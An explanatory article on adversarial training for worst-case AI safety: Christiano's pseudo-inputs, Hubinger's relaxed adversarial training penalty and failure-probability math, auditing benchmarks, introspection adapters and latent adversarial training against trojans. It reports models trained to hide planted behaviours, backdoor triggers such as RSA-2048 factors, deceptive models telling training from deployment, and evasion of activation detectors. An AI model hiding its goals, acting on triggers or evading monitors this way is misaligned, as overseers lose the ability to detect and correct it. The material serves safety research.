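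The investigator succeeded in about 37 percent of runs by conversation alone. The best tools, which had another AI write many varied prompts, raised this above 50 percent without looking inside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activations gave mixed results. One that answers questions about activations in ordinary language raised the success rate for detecting opposition to AI regulation from 0 to 88 percent in one group of models. But on the models trained most strongly not to confess, the internal tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone. The investigator also failed to use good evidence. For example, when a tool pointed to competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding tests, the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

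In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave hundreds of models known behaviors, then trained one small add-on to make any of these models describe its behavior when asked. With the add-on, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 59 percent of runs, compared with 53 percent for the next best tool and 44 percent for the best tool that reads activations. The lead may be smaller, since the best tool in AuditBench's full results reached 58 percent. When asked directly, 50 of the 56 models described their behavior correctly at least some of the time.

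The add-on did less well on a replica of Anthropic's 2025 model. It brought out 16 of the model's 52 behaviors, but the model never stated that it was pursuing a high score. That objective matters most for Christiano's purposes, because a model's objective determines what it will do in a new situation. The add-on also raises many false alarms, and models with no planted behavior often report having behaviors from the add-on's training data.

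The best tools fail in about four out of ten runs in these tests, and real audits could be harder. The investigator in the tests knows that there is something to find, and a behavior planted by brief extra training may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually.

### Training on what transparency reveals

Developers can apply adversarial training to the failures that transparency reveals. Christiano warns that many rounds of this could remove the failures people understand and leave the ones they don't.

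Suppose half of all training runs produce a malign model, and a transparency tool flags 90 percent of malign models and no benign ones. If developers discard every flagged model and retrain from scratch, the model they finally accept has about a 9 percent chance of being malign, down from 50 percent, though any malign model that gets through is one the tool can't detect. If they instead train a flagged model until the tool stops flagging it, gradient descent will favor any change that prevents the flag. Hiding the malign reasoning may take a smaller change than removing it, so the tool's earlier success rate no longer applies.

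Christiano would therefore train on such findings only if he had a great deal of faith in the tools. Developers without that faith should treat even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

Training can remove a warning sign and leave the problem in place. Sheshadri and colleagues trained AuditBench models not to confess to their hidden behaviors. In some of the models, the strongest version of this training cut confessions from about 51 percent of test prompts to about 2 percent, but the hidden behaviors remained. They did this deliberately, but it can also happen by accident. When training penalizes a model for stating bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model may stop stating them and still act on them. Researchers have also trained models to evade detectors that read internal activations. Whether a model becomes honest or learns to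 evade the detector seems to depend on how strongly it is trained against the detector and on whether honest behavior is the easier way to pass. In 2026, Christiano still regarded interpretability strong enough to train against as an ambitious research goal, and thought it less likely to succeed than the Alignment Research Center's approach.

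## What did pseudo-inputs and Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training add?

Looking inside a model may reveal a trigger that nobody can reproduce. Christiano gave an example in "Worst-case guarantees", his 2019 update of the essay. A model chooses a hard puzzle, such as factoring RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two primes, and behaves badly only when its input contains the solution. An adversary may understand this rule perfectly and still be unable to set it off, because nobody had factored the number when Christiano wrote. The model doesn't need to factor the number either, since it can check a solution by multiplying the two factors and comparing the result. If somebody eventually publishes the factors, every running copy of the model may come across them and behave badly.

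Christiano called the example silly, but the problem is more general. In 2019 Evan Hubinger pointed out in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that a model can use as a trigger any condition that is easier to check than to bring about, such as text dated 2030. Hubinger's example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. Such a proof may not exist, and in 2019 an adversary could not have shown that any input met this condition.

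### Describing an input instead of producing it

Christiano proposed letting the adversary submit a pseudo-input, which describes a situation in place of an actual input. The 2018 essay already contained the idea of relaxation, which means widening the set of allowed attacks, but the word "pseudo-input" comes from "Worst-case guarantees". For the model above, the adversary would submit "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". The overseer can't run the model on a description, so it has to work out from the model's internals what the model would do. If the model would do something intolerable, developers penalize it, even though nobody has seen the factors.

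Christiano set two conditions for pseudo-inputs. It must be easy enough for a model to behave acceptably on all of them, and if the model behaves unacceptably on any, the adversary must be able to find such a case easily. Allowing a wider range of descriptions as pseudo-inputs helps the adversary but can make the model's task impossible. No model could pass if the adversary could submit "a distribution over inputs that would cause the agent to want to kill everyone", because that description already includes the failure. The adversary can submit "an input that contains X", since a safe model can behave well whatever X is.

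The definition of "acceptable" also has to meet two conditions. People should be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and earns a high average reward, and requiring acceptable behavior every time shouldn't make a hard problem much harder. An engineering assistant that makes an honest mistake or does nothing is behaving acceptably, so ordinary training on average performance has to make it useful. Leaving usefulness to ordinary training keeps the worst-case requirement small, but this works only for tasks where people can clearly separate intolerable actions from the rest.

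### Hubinger's penalty

Hubinger developed the proposal in September 2019 from research he had done at OpenAI with Christiano as his mentor. He wanted to solve inner alignment, a term that he and his colleagues had introduced earlier that year. A model is inner aligned if the objective it pursues matches the one its developers trained it on. The two can differ. For example, if developers reward the engineering assistant for designs that reviewers approve, it may learn to pursue approval and behave perfectly as long as honest work is the best way to get it. In a new situation where honest work isn't the best way, the result could be a malign failure.

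Hubinger first wrote Christiano's scheme as a formula. M is the model, and Amp(M) is the overseer that amplification builds from copies of M. The overseer has two jobs:

- As the adversary, it names a pseudo-input α on which M is particularly likely to recommend an unacceptable action.
- As the checker C, it judges whether M is unacceptable on α, and answers 1 for yes or 0 for no.

The penalty in training is C(M, α). This version needs a rule to keep out unfair pseudo-inputs, and it punishes a failure that will almost certainly never happen as severely as one that is likely. Hubinger therefore replaced the yes-or-no verdict with two probabilities, both estimated by Amp(M):

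penalty = P(α occurs in deployment) × P(M behaves unacceptably, given that α occurs)

Suppose the overseer estimates a 30 percent chance that the factors of RSA-2048 will appear while the model is in use, and a 95 percent chance that the model will misbehave if they do. The penalty is 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285. If training lowers the second probability to 0.1 percent, the penalty falls to 0.0003. The formula also keeps the penalty low for a safe model when the description is unfair. For "an input that makes M want to kill everyone", the second probability is 1 for any model, but the first is close to 0 if M is safe.

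The product is the probability that the situation occurs and the model fails in it, so it can never exceed the total probability of failure. It is closest to that total when the adversary picks a description that covers most of the risk. In the extreme case, the adversary could submit "an input on which M behaves unacceptably". The probability of that situation occurring would then be the whole risk, and the overseer would have to estimate it with no help. Hubinger kept the adversary because it can describe the danger in a form that the overseer finds easy to check, and because developers can train it directly to find high penalties.

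Much now depends on how well the overseer can judge the chance that someone will factor RSA-2048, which the training data may not reveal. If the overseer based its estimate only on inputs that developers can generate, it would give the correct factors almost no chance of appearing and would miss the danger.

The Alignment Research Center has a similar plan, which is to estimate a model's chance of causing a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is small. Two 2024 posts about the center's research link to Hubinger's post, so their writers knew his work, but Christiano founded the center and could have brought the idea with him.

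### How much clean training proves

Some models might fail at random, with no trigger for an adversary to describe. Hubinger calculated how much a clean record in training says about them. Let p be the probability that the model behaves acceptably at each step, and assume that before training every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n acceptable steps, the probability density of p is (n+1)pⁿ. The model gets through m steps of deployment with probability pᵐ, so the chance of at least one failure is

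1 − ∫₀¹ (n+1)pⁿ · pᵐ dp = m/(m+n+1)

After a million training steps without a failure, the chance of at least one failure in deployment is about 1 percent over 10,000 steps, 50 percent over a million, and 99 percent over a hundred million. A clean training record is therefore reassuring only if deployment is much shorter than training, which is rarely true of a successful product.

The chance of disaster is lower if a single failure is survivable. Hubinger found numerically that if a disaster takes d failures, its chance is roughly the original chance raised to the power d. With two failures, 1 percent becomes one in ten thousand. If the two must be consecutive, the chance is far lower still. This doesn't help with the failures that worry Christiano most, because they rule out any later correction.

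The calculation assumes that deployment steps come from the same distribution as training steps. Under that assumption, even a deceptive model, one that behaves well in training only to avoid being changed, can only misbehave at random if it can't tell training from deployment. If it behaves well on each step with probability p, it survives n training steps with probability pⁿ and then misbehaves at least once in m deployment steps with probability 1 − pᵐ. The value of p that maximizes the product of these two probabilities gives a model that reaches deployment a failure chance of m/(m+n), almost exactly the same as before.

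A deceptive model that can tell training from deployment can behave perfectly for all n training steps and then fail on the first step where failure matters. The formula doesn't cover this case. Current models sometimes say they suspect they are being tested. Suspicion is weaker than knowledge, and a model that suspects a test everywhere can't use that suspicion to choose when to fail. But developers can no longer assume that a model treats a test like any other input.

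Hubinger also discussed failures that may not yet exist when the overseer inspects the model. A model might be honest only because it hasn't reasoned long enough to work out what it would gain from deception. Another might itself run a learning process, so the overseer would have to vouch for both the model and whatever that process produces. Another might learn to predict the overseer's verdicts and misbehave only where it predicts the overseer will approve.

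### Why it comes down to transparency

The overseer consists of copies of the model, so the model must supervise itself. Hubinger divided the resulting difficulty into two problems. The recursion problem is how to keep Amp(M) acceptable when M is not. The oversight problem is how an acceptable overseer can detect and correct an unacceptable model.

For the recursion problem, he suggested building the overseer from an older version of the model that developers already trust. Suppose a model would need at least 1,000 training steps from that version to become able to deceive it. Developers would save every version and have the trusted one examine them before the thousandth step. If the latest version is bad, the overseer can use binary search to find where the bad behavior began in about ten checks, and developers then retrain from just before that point. The method only has to work on the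 models that training passes through, but it requires knowing how quickly a model could learn to deceive its predecessor.

The oversight problem comes with four requirements:

1. If the overseer puts the chance of unacceptable behavior below some small limit ε, the true chance must be below ε.
2. For every model whose true chance is above ε, some pseudo-input must exist that would convince the overseer of this.
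3. The adversary must be able to find that pseudo-input without too much difficulty.
4. Developers must be able to find an acceptable model that the overseer can confidently place below ε.

The second and third requirements are easier to meet than they look, because the overseer can treat a model as unsafe until convinced otherwise. The adversary can help by pointing to any plausible failure that the visible parts of the model don't rule out. But the overseer will be equally suspicious of a good model that nobody understands. This makes the fourth requirement the hardest, since even a capable and safe model will fail it unless the overseer can see that the model is safe.

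Hubinger concluded that the proposal mostly works if developers have a practical way to make models transparent enough, and otherwise has little chance. The overseer would need more information about the model than the model itself has, including what the model would do in situations that nobody can construct and what objective any search inside it optimizes for. He expected developers to need a combination of inspecting finished models, rewarding transparency in training and designing models with a more readable structure.

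With pseudo-inputs, the adversary no longer has to factor RSA-2048, but somebody must still predict how the model would react to the factors, and that requires an understanding of the model that transparency research has not yet provided. Hubinger's requirements do give transparency researchers a clearer target, because they specify which questions the tools have to answer and show that finding flaws in bad models is not enough.

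One commenter warned that training on the checker's verdicts could teach a model to hide its faults. Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the checker only has to work before the model becomes deceptive. Until then, the model isn't trying to fool the checker, and the danger is ordinary overfitting, where a model picks up accidental features of its training signal. He hoped to use the checker to enforce a simple property that rules out deception, such as myopia, meaning that a model cares only about the immediate result of its current output. His reply depends on catching the problem early, because a model that became deceptive between two checks could learn to hide its faults, as the commenter had warned.

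*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, offers a partial safeguard. It credits Christiano with the factoring example and advises developers to check a model with different techniques from those used to train it. If they plan to inspect the finished model's activations, they may be wise to keep those interpretability tools away from the judge that scores it in training. They then have a test that the model has not learned to pass, but fewer tools for improving the model.

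Another dispute concerned what a transparent model would look like. Hubinger sketched one with separate parts for its picture of the world, its search for good actions and the objective behind that search, so that an overseer could check the objective directly. Shah doubted that future models would divide this way, since intelligence could take many other forms. He thought the division was useful for study but was wary of it as a plan. Someone replied that the division was a minor part of the post, and Shah dropped the opinion from his newsletter because he couldn't say exactly what bothered him.

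Hubinger's alternative was a model that only predicts and has no objective. A commenter asked how such a model could forecast Apple's share price on the day of an iPhone launch. A very accurate model might have to search for solutions itself to judge whether Apple's engineers had overcome some technical problem. Both doubts concern Hubinger's examples, which the four requirements don't depend on. But without a division of this kind, it is harder to say what an overseer should look for.

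Five of the proposals in Hubinger's "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI" (2020) use relaxed adversarial training to keep the trained model's objective aligned. According to a later commenter who had talked with him, Hubinger had come to prefer checking a property such as myopia directly, without pseudo-inputs.

### Attacking a model's internals

Christiano's 2018 list also included relaxing the adversary's task by giving it control over part of the model's internal computation. In June 2022, a proposal on the Alignment Forum developed this idea under the name latent adversarial training. It was presented as a form of relaxed adversarial training and included thanks to Hubinger for discussions, so in this case the influence is documented.

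It calls the model the Agent and the adversary the Surgeon. While the Agent processes an input, the Surgeon changes some of its activations, for example by adding 5 to the output of one neuron. Developers then train the Agent to behave well despite these changes. To attack the RSA-2048 model, the Surgeon doesn't need the factors or a description of them, because some signal inside the model must change when the factors appear, and the Surgeon can change that signal directly.

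A Surgeon without limits would always win. If developers want a language model never to write the word "kill", the Surgeon could push the last layer's activations toward that word, and developers would learn nothing about the model. The proposal would therefore keep the Surgeon away from the last few layers, let it change perhaps 10 percent of the activations in a layer, and cap the size of each change. Even with these limits, the training might penalize a safe model for a useful ability, such as predicting how a dishonest opponent would act. It might also fail if the model's trigger is scrambled across so many neurons that no small change sets it off. According to the proposal, the method can't fix a model that is already skilled at deception and has to start early in training.

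In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on failures that did not appear in training. They credit it to Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, who used it in 2018 to make image classifiers more robust. The technique therefore has a second origin in mainstream machine learning, although the reasoning is close to Christiano's. They note that some internal states cannot result from any real input, and that this relaxation might let the method reach failures developers haven't identified.

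Split a network into a first part f and a second part g, so that its output on input x is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training looks for the small change δ to the input that makes the error as large as possible, then adjusts the network to reduce that error:

minimize over the network: Σ max over δ of error(g(f(x + δ)), y)

Here y is the correct answer, the sum runs over the training examples, and δ may not exceed a fixed size. Latent adversarial training moves the change inside the network:

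minimize over the network: Σ max over δ of error(g(f(x) + δ), y)

Casper and colleagues first planted trojans in each network. They then trained it further on clean data, which contained no triggers, using ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random changes to the activations. They compared how much the best trade-offs between robustness and accuracy on normal data improved under each method.

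Researchers planted eight trojans in an image classifier. A small patch triggered four of them, and an ordinary feature in some photographs triggered the other four. Latent training improved the trade-off by 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for patch trojans and for 18 kinds of attack that neither method had trained on. Its advantage was only 1.5 percent for the trojans with natural triggers. In a second test, the researchers used Redwood Research's injury data and planted trojans by repeating each of eight mislabeled examples 250 times. Latent training's advantage in that test was about 1 percent, both for removing trojans and for resisting attacks written by people.

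They also experimented with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Latent training usually helped here too, but in some configurations both kinds of adversarial training made the model more susceptible to its trojans. Hubinger and his colleagues had seen a similar effect in their trojan experiment the same year. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't easily tell whether training has weakened or strengthened the trojan.

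These results support the method more as a defense against unfamiliar attacks than as a way to prevent malign failures. The largest gains came from image classifiers, whose trojans only made them mislabel images. No network in the image or injury tests had a hidden goal or tried to recognize when it was being trained. The small gain for natural triggers is also discouraging, because a trigger that nobody planted is more likely to resemble an ordinary feature than a pasted patch.

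Sheshadri and colleagues later developed a version of the method that aimed the internal changes at particular harmful behaviors. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how the untargeted version affects a model's internals. They compared three variants of Llama 2 by suppressing the internal signal that leads the model to refuse harmful requests. When they derived this signal from each variant's own activations, the latently trained model still refused 17 percent of the time, the standard model 20 percent, and a model trained with changes to its input representation 38 percent. The latently trained model refused more often when the signal came from one of the other variants.

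The training had concentrated the refusal signal. Two directions in the trained model's activations accounted for about 74 percent of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, compared with roughly 54 percent in the standard model. A concentrated signal is easier for an attacker to remove, and presumably easier for an overseer to find. The attack requires access to the model's internals, and Casper and colleagues did not set out to defend against attackers with that access. Abbas and colleagues tested only one small model.
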